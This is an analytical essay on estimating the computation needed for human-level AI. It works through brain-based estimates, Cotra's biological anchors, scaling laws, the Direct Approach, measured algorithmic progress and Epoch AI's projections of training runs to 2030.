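Carlsmith stops at the third row. He thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley equations already contain more detail than the brain's tasks need, and suspects that a large share of computational neuroscientists with a view would agree. Simpler models have been fairly successful at predicting when real neurons fire, and artificial networks do complex work with units as simple as those in the first row. The last two rows come from attempts to copy one cell as exactly as possible, and nobody has shown that thinking depends on such precision. The estimates in every row may also be too high, because they count computation for every neuron at every moment,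 even when nothing is happening. Paul Christiano, the Open Philanthropy adviser, suggested that a program could let a neuron's inputs build up for a while and then compute its spikes all at once.

The range must also cover learning and the signals that the basic picture leaves out. Learning changes the strength of synapses, and Carlsmith expects the computation needed to model this to fit within 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, though he considers it a significant source of uncertainty. The omitted signals include gases that drift between cells, direct electrical links, and the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. His best guess is that these add little to the total, because each is slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant than ordinary spikes.

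### Testing the method on a chip

Nobody can test these figures against a working model of a brain, even a tiny one. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

The method can be tried on a computer chip, since engineers know how many FLOP/s a chip performs. Nvidia's V100 processor has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, which can switch about 10^9 times a second. If we treat transistors as Carlsmith treats synapses and allow one FLOP per switch, the chip appears to perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but it actually performs about 10^14. The estimate is about 200,000 times too high because a single multiplication requires a great many transistors to switch.

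If neurons, like transistors, work in large groups to produce one useful result, counting their signals will overstate the computation a computer needs to match the brain. The comparison does not show by how much, because a synapse may do more than a transistor. But it supports Carlsmith's view that the arguments for figures below 10^13 FLOP/s are stronger than those for figures above 10^17.

Better data would not necessarily settle the matter. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple processor used in early home computers. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, their analysis failed to recover how the chip organises its processing. Because the evidence is so limited, experts tend to rely on a starting assumption. Some assume a simple model of the neuron is enough until shown that more detail matters,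 while others assume all the biological detail is needed until shown that some can be left out. Participants at a 2007 workshop on simulating whole brains leaned towards a level of detail that would require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, but they were not a random sample of experts.

### Scaling up from sight

The functional method doesn't require deciding which details of a neuron matter. Its classic subject is the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing and sends the result to the brain through about a million fibres. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10^9 calculations a second, assuming that the job is to detect edges and motion. But the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to changes in the light. Later researchers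 trained neural networks to predict the firing of the retina's output cells, and Open Philanthropy estimates that such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina.

These estimates for one small organ are four or five orders of magnitude apart, and neither shows how much computation is enough. Moravec's program would do only part of the retina's work. The networks don't do all of it either, and they may use far more computation than necessary, because their designers were trying to predict the cells' responses accurately rather than with little computation.

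Scaling an estimate for the retina up to the whole brain means multiplying it by the ratio of their sizes, which is between 10^3 and 10^6 depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure for the retina then gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain, and neural network models of the retina give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Open Philanthropy treats the second range as only weak evidence that 10^17 FLOP/s is too low, because the retina is more specialised than the rest of the brain and changes less with experience.

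A second functional estimate uses the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. A network called EfficientNet-B2 sorts a photograph into one of 1,000 categories with about 10^9 FLOP. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Open Philanthropy guesses that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, and that this kind of recognition occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which holds 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. Scaling the resulting 10^12 FLOP/s up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other guesses give totals from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and Open Philanthropy calls its own inputs "very made-up". Still, someone who favours a total well above 10^17 FLOP/s would have to believe that doing the work of 1 per cent of the primary visual cortex takes about a thousand times the network's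 10^10 FLOP/s.

Open Philanthropy also reports, without having checked them, two estimates based on the rate at which the brain moves information. The research group AI Impacts put that rate at 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 "traversed edges" a second, a unit that engineers use for supercomputers, and multiplied it by the 500 to 600 FLOP that supercomputers perform for each edge to get 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Christiano made a similar comparison with a V100 and concluded that the chip moves information at least as well as the brain, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Both estimates combine a biological measurement, the rate at which information moves in the brain, with a ratio of arithmetic to information movement that comes from chip design. A brain or a future machine need not have the same ratio.

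### Why another estimate is a million times higher

In a blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) estimated the brain's computing power at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The fastest computer of July 2013 reached about 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s in practical use, and he concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

Dettmers models each neuron as a small image-recognition network because dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, can produce their own spikes and so process information before it reaches the cell body. To get his total, he multiplies 86 billion neurons by 200 spikes a second, by 10,000 synapses per neuron over five time steps, and by 1,250 operations for the dendrites (five branches on each of 50 dendrites, over five time steps). In the terms of the mechanistic method, that means 8.6 ×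 10^14 synapses, 200 spikes a second and 6,250 FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse.

His number of synapses falls within Carlsmith's range, so the difference comes from the other two numbers. His firing rate is 200 times the highest value Carlsmith allows, and his figure for the computation needed for each spike arrival is about 60 times the highest. Together they make his total about 10,000 times 10^17, and a million times the 10^15 that Carlsmith considers more likely than not to be enough.

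The brain uses too little energy for its neurons to fire 200 times a second. A typical spike in the cortex releases at least 10^10 kT, or about 4 × 10^-11 joules. If only the quarter of the brain's neurons in the cerebrum fired at that rate, and the others used no energy, the spikes would take about 180 watts, while the whole brain uses at most 20.

The figure of 6,250 FLOP per arrival has a different problem. Dettmers multiplies the number of synapses on a neuron by the number of branches, which counts a separate calculation for every pairing of the two, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could add up the inputs on each branch and then combine the branches. With 10,000 synapses and 250 branches, this takes about 10,250 operations per step instead of 2.5 million. The averages are also doubtful, since he says that 50 billion of the brain's neurons are tiny cells with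 about four dendrites and 15 inputs each.

Dettmers nevertheless calls his figure a lower bound, because it leaves out the work of proteins, genes, glia and much else. It would at most be a lower bound on the processing that goes on in a brain, whereas his conclusion about this century needs a lower bound on the processing any machine would need to perform the brain's tasks. He gives three reasons for treating the first as the second. He thinks it arrogant to expect better algorithms than the brain's when nobody understands how the brain learns. He argues that evolution must have optimised the brain thoroughly, because it uses so much energy that our ancestors could not have sustained one this size without cooking. He also objects that the claim that better algorithms exist is unfalsifiable, since no failure to find one could refute it.

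Dettmers's point about ignorance applies equally to his own view, since people who don't understand how the brain learns can't know that its method needs the fewest operations. The evolutionary argument is the best of the three, but evolution was under pressure to save calories, not operations. If some operations take the brain almost no energy, it may use far more of them than a computer would need. He is right that no failed search could refute the claim that a better algorithm exists. But that isn't evidence that none exists, which is what anyone who says that AI needs at least 10^21 FLOP/s is claiming. Dettmers partly concedes the point when he notes that aeroplanes fly without copying the complicated motion of birds. He agrees that AI need not replicate every detail of the brain and asks where to draw the line. The rows of Carlsmith's table of neuron models differ in where they draw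 it.

Estimates differ partly because some measurements are poor or badly chosen, but mostly because people are estimating different things. Reproducing what a brain does takes much less computation than reproducing how its parts behave. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a brain would take from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model that treats groups of neurons as units, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for one that tracks individual molecules. Both figures could be correct because they describe different simulations.

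All these figures are sufficient estimates. If they are right, a computer with that much running compute could match a brain, given the right software and enough memory. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, an online post, treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what human-level AI needs, and mentions Yudkowsky's claim that the real requirement is ridiculously small. Raising a sufficient estimate from 10^15 to 10^21 means that fewer real computers meet it, but it is not evidence that less compute would fail. Christiano suspected that the brain performs at least some tasks by nearly the most efficient method possible and uses most of its resources to do so. If he is right, the brain's computation would be close to a necessary estimate for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea, and nobody has identified such a task.

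### A lifetime of learning

Training a neural network takes far more computation than running it once. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, as much as classifying a billion images. A person who recognised ten images a second would need about three years to see that many.

The simplest estimate of training compute from the brain is the compute it uses over a lifetime, 10^24 FLOP, or 10^15 FLOP/s for thirty years. The thirty years are not in doubt, so all the uncertainty comes from the running compute. Carlsmith's favoured range for running compute gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and the wider range of 10^12 to 10^21 FLOP/s gives 10^21 to 10^30 FLOP.

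The lifetime figure is enough computation only for a learner that starts with what a newborn has, not for the methods developers have now. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about twenty times the lifetime figure, and it could not do everything an adult can. The figure isn't a minimum either, because it comes from a single kind of learner, which spent much of its time asleep, eating or idle.

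### Cotra's anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to turn such figures into a forecast. In her report, usually known as Bio Anchors, she estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI capable enough to transform the world. Since nobody knew, she started from several quantities that could serve as guides, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | Idea behind it | Training compute (FLOP) |
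|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A machine learns as efficiently as a child | 10^24 |
| Neural network | Developers train a network with the brain's running compute, at the efficiency of existing methods | 10^30, 10^33 or 10^36 |
| Genome | Training must set about as many numbers as the human genome can store | 10^33 |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past | 10^41 |

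The neural network anchor has three values because the compute needed for training depends on what Cotra called the horizon, the length of the tasks that the system must learn to carry out. A network that can learn from tasks lasting seconds gets feedback quickly and needs about 10^30 FLOP, while one that must learn from tasks lasting years needs about a million times more.

The evolution anchor multiplies roughly a billion years, or about 10^16 seconds, by the 10^25 FLOP/s that all the animals alive at one time might perform between them. Nearly all of that computation took place in nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that Cotra could ignore every other animal. (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective that the blogger Scott Alexander published in February 2026, gives 10^45 for this anchor, but her inputs multiply to 10^41.)

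Cotra gave each anchor a weight, combined them into a range of possible requirements, and compared that range with the computation developers could afford each year. She allowed for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. She thought such an AI would more likely than not exist by around 2050.

The lifetime and evolution anchors estimate the computation used by processes that produced human minds, so in principle those amounts are sufficient. In practice, the evolution anchor counts nervous systems but omits the bodies and environments that tested them, and if evolution was lucky, repeating its work might produce nothing. The genome and neural network anchors rest on assumptions about how machine learning scales, and no one has yet confirmed that a network trained with 10^33 FLOP would reach the goal. None of the anchors shows how much computation is necessary. Together they can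 support the claim that brute force would probably succeed once developers can afford some very large amount of computation, but not the claim that AI will not arrive before then.

Yudkowsky made a more radical objection in 2021. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year computers could first draw 20 watts. Machines use resources differently from brains, so the power or number of operations a brain uses does not predict how much a machine will use. He also thought that a new approach to AI would probably overtake any forecast that assumed decades of gradual progress. The 100-watt argument he later made with Soares is consistent with this objection, because they used the figure to show what is possible, not to make a forecast.

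Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were meant to bound the date, not pinpoint it. On his reading, they mark out a broad range and support loose claims, such as that transformative AI will more likely than not arrive this century. This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection. If computing keeps growing and brute force works, developers will eventually have enough computing to meet even a very large estimate of what would suffice, so such an estimate can bound the date from above. It can't bound the date from below, because a method that needs less computing could arrive at any time, and Yudkowsky was arguing mainly that AI might come much sooner.

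### How the forecast turned out

By February 2026, Astral Codex Ten considered a date in the 2050s far too late and put current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. It attributed the error more to growth rates than to the anchors. In 2025, John Crox had compared the forecast with data from Epoch AI, the research institute behind the estimates of chip efficiency described earlier. Cotra had expected effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. She was nearly right about spending and the price of chips, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, and they improved by about 200 per cent. She had based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, lowered that study's rate for several reasons, and said that this was the part of the model she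 had researched least.

A rough calculation shows why this mattered so much. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, ten orders of magnitude below the middle anchors. At growth of 3.6 times a year, developers would need 18 years to reach them, or longer if spending growth slowed, as Cotra expected. At 10.7 times a year, they would need less than ten years, reaching 10^33 FLOP in about 2030. Crox got the same year by putting Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model. At the faster rate, an error of three orders of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by only three years.

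Astral Codex Ten adds that the choice of anchors made little difference. The highest and lowest cancel out, and using only the brain-based figure with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. This defence is weaker than it looks, because averaging several estimates reduces error if each is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, and the computing done by nematodes is not a measurement of what an AI needs. If the extreme anchors only cancel, the forecast rests on the middle ones, and the retrospective's best evidence for those is that they match how far AI "subjectively feels" from the goal.

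The retrospective counts one anchor as refuted. Its horizon, the shortest, was too short, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds but lack general human ability. The retrospective says that the new approach Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. It considers the change around 2024, when developers began to have models use much more computation on each answer, too small to qualify, though this is partly a matter of definition. It grants that his reasoning correctly pointed to earlier dates. Nobody can check the 10^33 figure until someone builds the AI in question.

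### Energy barriers from brain simulation

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) start from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. They conclude that present chip technology makes superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, though they do not think it impossible in principle.

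Blue Brain's computer drew about 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons. A human brain has 10,000 times as many, so Stiefel and Coggan multiply by 10,000 and get 2.7 gigawatts. The computer also needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity, about 30,000 times slower than a living brain, so they multiply by 30,000. They conclude that brains are 2.7 × 10^13 times as energy-efficient as chips. They multiply that ratio by the brain's 12 watts, then by three because they assume a superintelligence must surpass us as far as we surpass chimpanzees, whose brains are a third the size of ours. The result is 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. If the machine has to outthink all eight billion people combined, the figure rises to 7.8 × 10^24 watts.

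The paper gives the ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to 12 watts as 9 × 10^8, but the correct value is about 2.3 × 10^8, so every later figure is about four times too high. The correction hardly matters because the total is hundreds of times the national supply.

The argument depends on a premise that Stiefel and Coggan, unusually, state openly. They hold that a machine can equal human intelligence only by carrying out computations of the same complexity in the same time, and they refuse to count "shortcuts" through clever programming. They compare a car with an ox, which work differently but need the same energy to pull a cart a given distance. The load and the road determine the work needed to pull a cart, whatever pulls it. Thinking has no such fixed requirement, since two programs can give the same answer with very different numbers of operations. By Stiefel and Coggan's reasoning, an engineer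 who simulated every transistor of a V100 at one FLOP per switch would need 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s to reproduce a chip that performs 10^14, and could wrongly conclude that no affordable computer will ever match a V100.

Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but argue that it must still do the same amount of computation, and that even a thousandfold reduction would not close the gap. However, the amount they attribute to the brain is physically implausible. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP for each second of thought, while the brain's 12 watts can erase at most 4 × 10^21 bits a second at body temperature. The brain can't be doing anything like as much computation as the simulation unless it does almost all of it without erasing information. Most of the simulation's arithmetic goes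 into tracking chemistry, and a different machine could do the same thinking without tracking it.

Their figure is therefore at best a sufficient estimate for a machine that simulates brains as Blue Brain does, on the hardware of the time. It supports the conclusion that nobody will reach superintelligence by simulating brains this way on such hardware. To rule out every other route, they would have to give a necessary estimate.

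Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to put other values into their formula. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain and the B200's peak FP16 efficiency, a machine three times as capable as one person would draw about 750 watts, less than a trillionth of their figure. A machine three times as capable as all eight billion people together would still need 6 × 10^12 watts, five times US generating capacity, but at 10^13 FLOP/s per brain it would need about a twentieth of that capacity. So whether existing capacity would be enough depends on both how much computation a brain's work requires and whether a superintelligence has to do the work of every living person at once. Stiefel and Coggan argue that it must, because each person contributes a different task to the success of the species. But most of what eight billion brains do is the same work repeated, such as seeing, walking and following a conversation,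 and a machine would not have to do that eight billion times to outthink them.

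## Requirements estimated from current models and past progress

Forecasters can estimate compute requirements from existing AI systems without any comparison with a brain. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so that much training compute is enough to produce a system like GPT-4, whose abilities anyone can test by using it. This method can't estimate the compute needed for an ability that no system has yet. For that, forecasters extend a pattern from past models, and their bridging premise is that the pattern will continue.

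### Scaling laws

Language models learn by predicting text, assigning a probability to every possible next token. A model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always assigned it a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of training compute, C. According to the magazine Asterisk, a model with ten times the compute has a loss about 11 per cent lower, which makes loss proportional to C^-0.05. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a more detailed version, often called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

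L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), D is the number of tokens of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Hoffmann's group fitted the other constants to the results of many training runs. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a developer with compute C has to choose N and D so that 6ND = C. The fitted values of α and β are about 0.34 and 0.28, which means that with the best choice of N and D, the loss above E is proportional to C^-0.15. Ten times the compute cuts this part of the loss by about 30 per cent, and halving it takes about ninety times the compute.

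Forecasting a model's loss is not enough to forecast what it can do. Loss is an average over all tokens, many of which test only spelling, grammar and stock phrases, while a single wrong symbol can ruin a proof. A model with 11 per cent lower loss might be much better at mathematics or no better at all. Asterisk explains the figure by pointing to models that people had already used. GPT-2 tended to lapse into repetition after about a paragraph, and GPT-3 could reliably stay on topic. These examples show what past losses meant in practice, but not what a model could do at a loss that none has reached.

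Some researchers try to predict test scores directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law in the training budget when the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. If their result holds up, forecasters could predict test scores without predicting loss first, but they would still have to say which score corresponds to doing a scientist's job.

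### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to get from loss to human-level ability, now known as the Direct Approach. A judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. An ideal judge would know how likely a person and the model each were to write every token, so each token would shift the odds a little. The average shift in log odds per token is L − E, where L is the model's loss and E is the loss of a perfect predictor of human writing. To be 90 per cent sure, the ideal judge needs about 1.8/(L − E) tokens, or about 180 at a gap of 0.01. Real judges are slower, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this number by a slowdown factor.

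The next step is to choose the length of text over which a model must fool an expert. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which turns the method into a forecast, bases this length on a typical scientific paper of about 5,600 tokens. If an expert who has read that many tokens still can't reliably tell whether a model wrote them, Barnett and Besiroglu infer that the model is at least as competent as the people who write such papers. The scaling law then gives the training compute needed to reach the required loss.

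The last conversion magnifies every uncertainty in the earlier ones. Because the gap shrinks only as C^-0.15, the compute required grows as the 6.5th power of the ratio of the text's length to the slowdown. The table applies the 2022 law to a 5,600-token paper, using three slowdown values from Epoch AI's model.

| Judge's slowdown relative to the ideal | Training compute required (FLOP) |
|---|---|
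| 10 times (15th percentile) | about 10^36 |
| 53 times (median) | about 10^31 |
| 290 times (85th percentile) | about 10^26 |

Nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges can spot a model's writing, so Epoch AI estimated these slowdowns partly from an internal poll and calls the factor perhaps its most subjective input. The poll also produced a range for the length of text, from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which alone changes the requirement by 13 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's biological anchors for a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude. Their own range is not much narrower, but they point out that experiments could narrow it, for instance by timing volunteers sorting human text from machine text. No comparable experiment could show whether an AI has to repeat the work of evolution.

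The method also assumes that the 2022 law holds at compute many orders of magnitude beyond the levels tested, and that a law fitted to internet text applies to scientific writing. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, an online post about the approach, interpreted E as the loss that one architecture and training method would reach in the limit, which need not be the loss of a perfect predictor of human writing. In that case, a model could come arbitrarily close to E and its text could still be easy to tell from a person's. The step from indistinguishable text to competence is also doubtful, because a judge who sees only the text of a paper can't check whether the experiments it reports took place.

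Barnett and Besiroglu claim only an upper bound, because a system, such as a Go program, can be competent without resembling a person. Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the method, describes its result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed. The result therefore estimates how much compute would be sufficient. To get a date, Epoch AI had to turn the bound into a central estimate, so it moved every value two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale. A requirement of 10^31 FLOP thus became about 2 × 10^29. The model then gave a 57 per cent chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would be feasible by 2030. That figure depends at least as much on the polls and the adjustment as on the scaling law.

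### The requirement falls over time

A compute requirement taken from existing models also goes out of date, because developers learn to get the same performance from less compute. gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's research survey *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates from this and similar cases that the compute needed for a given MMLU score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

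Two studies from December 2025 tried to measure the rate more generally. The first, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. It gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, assumes that a model scores 50 per cent when the two are equal, and chooses the values that best fit 1,324 actual scores. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5's is 2.65.

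Ho and colleagues then assumed that capability = k ln C + b, where C is compute, k is the gain from compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they needed models that differ in compute but share a training recipe, and only three families from Meta, with four models each, provided enough data. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.30 a year. A developer with unchanged methods would need e^(0.30/0.168), or about six, times as much compute to match that yearly gain, so they conclude that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year. The three families give different values of k, however, and the plausible range for the yearly fall runs from none to fiftyfold.

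The other study, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is by Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. Scher measured the fall more simply. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, he listed the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average of the lines. After considering other research, Scher settled on a 20-fold annual fall, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

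Part of the difference comes from what each study measures. Scher measures how quickly others catch up once someone has reached a capability. His figures include the savings from distillation, in which a latecomer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models where they can identify them. They also tried a version of Scher's method in an appendix, got a median of about tenfold with a range from 2 to 400, and considered it unreliable. Scher replied that their preferred method depends on only 12 models.

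In the comments on Scher's post, Rohin Shah, who worked on the other study, pointed out that Scher's lines range from almost no fall to absurdly large ones. The line for a score of 45, for example, falls about 30,000-fold a year. It starts with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with much less. Algorithms did not become ten times more efficient in that week. Shah at first thought that Grok 3 and one other model accounted for the whole result, but he withdrew the claim after Scher removed both and still got a median of 16. They agreed that the older figure of threefold a year is too low for catching up.

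Scher and Shah also made predictions. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP by 29 September 2026, and Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23. The index has since changed, and the world's best models scored only 53 on version 4.3 when Artificial Analysis announced it in September 2026. Testing the predictions therefore requires running new models on the old version.

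The table shows how much the choice of rate matters. The last column gives the time a requirement would take to fall a thousandfold, for example from 10^30 FLOP to 10^27.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Stated range | Time to fall a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 6.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI's survey | 10× | 2× to 50× | 3 years |
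| Scher | 20× | 2× to 200× | 2.3 years |

Suppose someone argues that AI can't do a certain job because a model able to do it would need 10^30 FLOP and nobody can afford more than 10^27. At these rates, the argument would fail within two to seven years even if no one built a larger computer. At the lowest rate that Ho and colleagues allow, the argument would hold indefinitely.

These rates may not continue, and they may not measure what they seem to. Epoch AI thinks that better data, including text written by other models, explains much of the gain, and that some innovations help more as models grow. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend lines to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. Much of the measured progress could therefore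 come from using a few old ideas at larger scale, and if so, it would slow down if training runs stopped growing. The estimates can also be biased if the developers with the best algorithms tend to use unusually large or small amounts of compute. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill calculated that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than Epoch's 2024 estimate.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

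Many forecasts assume that a more capable model needs more training compute, and for years OpenAI's models fitted that assumption well. Each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the next step in that pattern at 10^27 FLOP. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still the more capable model, scoring 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale to GPT-4.5's 2.09.

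The explanation lies in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. In post-training, developers adapt it to particular kinds of task. Until 2024, they typically used a hundred times less compute for post-training than for pre-training. Researchers then found post-training methods that teach a model to reason at length before it answers. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a model reach the same performance with about ten times less pre-training compute. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and more experiments, so it applied the new methods to a smaller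 model.

This is a clear counterexample to the claim that the model with more training compute is always more capable, but it doesn't show that compute had stopped helping. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. The k of Ho and colleagues predicts a gain of 0.39 from that alone, and Ho and colleagues observed a gain of 0.49. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, reached a similar conclusion by extending the trend of Meta's eight Llama 3 models. GPT-4.5 was about as good as its compute would suggest, but OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute.

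A defender of the assumption could say that GPT-5 had more effective compute than GPT-4.5. By Ho and colleagues' formula, GPT-5's advantage was worth about 28 times more compute. But they calculate the quality of a model's software from its capability, after allowing for its actual compute, so the claim that capability rises with effective compute measured this way is nearly true by definition. It becomes informative only when someone predicts the software gains in advance.

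Estimates of training compute also leave out some of the compute used to develop and run a model. Epoch AI counts only the final run that produced each model. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. If a larger model wrote some of a smaller model's training data, it is unclear whether the larger model's training should count as well. Training estimates also exclude the compute used to run a model, which is greater for each answer when the model reasons at length.

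### Training runs in 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI published a study of how large a training run could be by 2030. It is a good example of this section's kind of argument because it separates how much compute will be available from what a model trained with that compute could do. The compute used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, and the study examined four constraints that might stop this growth.

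| Possible limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power from sites across the US (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Manufacture of chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in steps that must happen in sequence | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first constraint it would hit. Its estimate of the power needed starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and 27 megawatts. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expects chips to become four times as efficient, low-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed 24-fold, to about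 6 gigawatts, or roughly 200 times what Llama used. These are estimates about engineering and industry, but each has a clear meaning and a source that others can check.

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, which was about 10,000 times larger than GPT-2's. The study therefore suggests that by 2030 we might see an advance as drastic as the one from GPT-2, which produced rudimentary text, to GPT-4, which could solve sophisticated problems. This inference depends on the premise that equal multiples of compute bring equal gains in capability.

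That premise has some support, because capability on Ho and colleagues' scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Using their k, a 10,000-fold increase in compute with GPT-4's methods would add about 1.5 to its capability, or one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Using the k of each of the three Meta families separately gives between 1.1 and 1.8. But these estimates extend a line fitted to Meta's models to a run 5,000 times larger than the largest of them. The scale is also built from test scores, so equal increases on it need not be equally useful.

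The comparison also attributes every change between GPT-2 and GPT-4 to compute. If software improved threefold a year over those four years, effective compute grew about 800,000-fold, not 10,000-fold. At the same rate from 2023 to 2030, software improvements would multiply the effective compute of a 10,000-fold larger run by more than 2,000. If so, Epoch AI's comparison understates the growth in effective compute by 2030, although each further multiple may bring a smaller gain.

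Two years later, the supply of power and money is broadly consistent with the study. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, published in September, lists Colossus 2 as the largest, at about 946 megawatts. That is close to the bottom of the study's single-site range, with four years to go. In the study, growth depended on companies being willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, though much of that is for serving customers.

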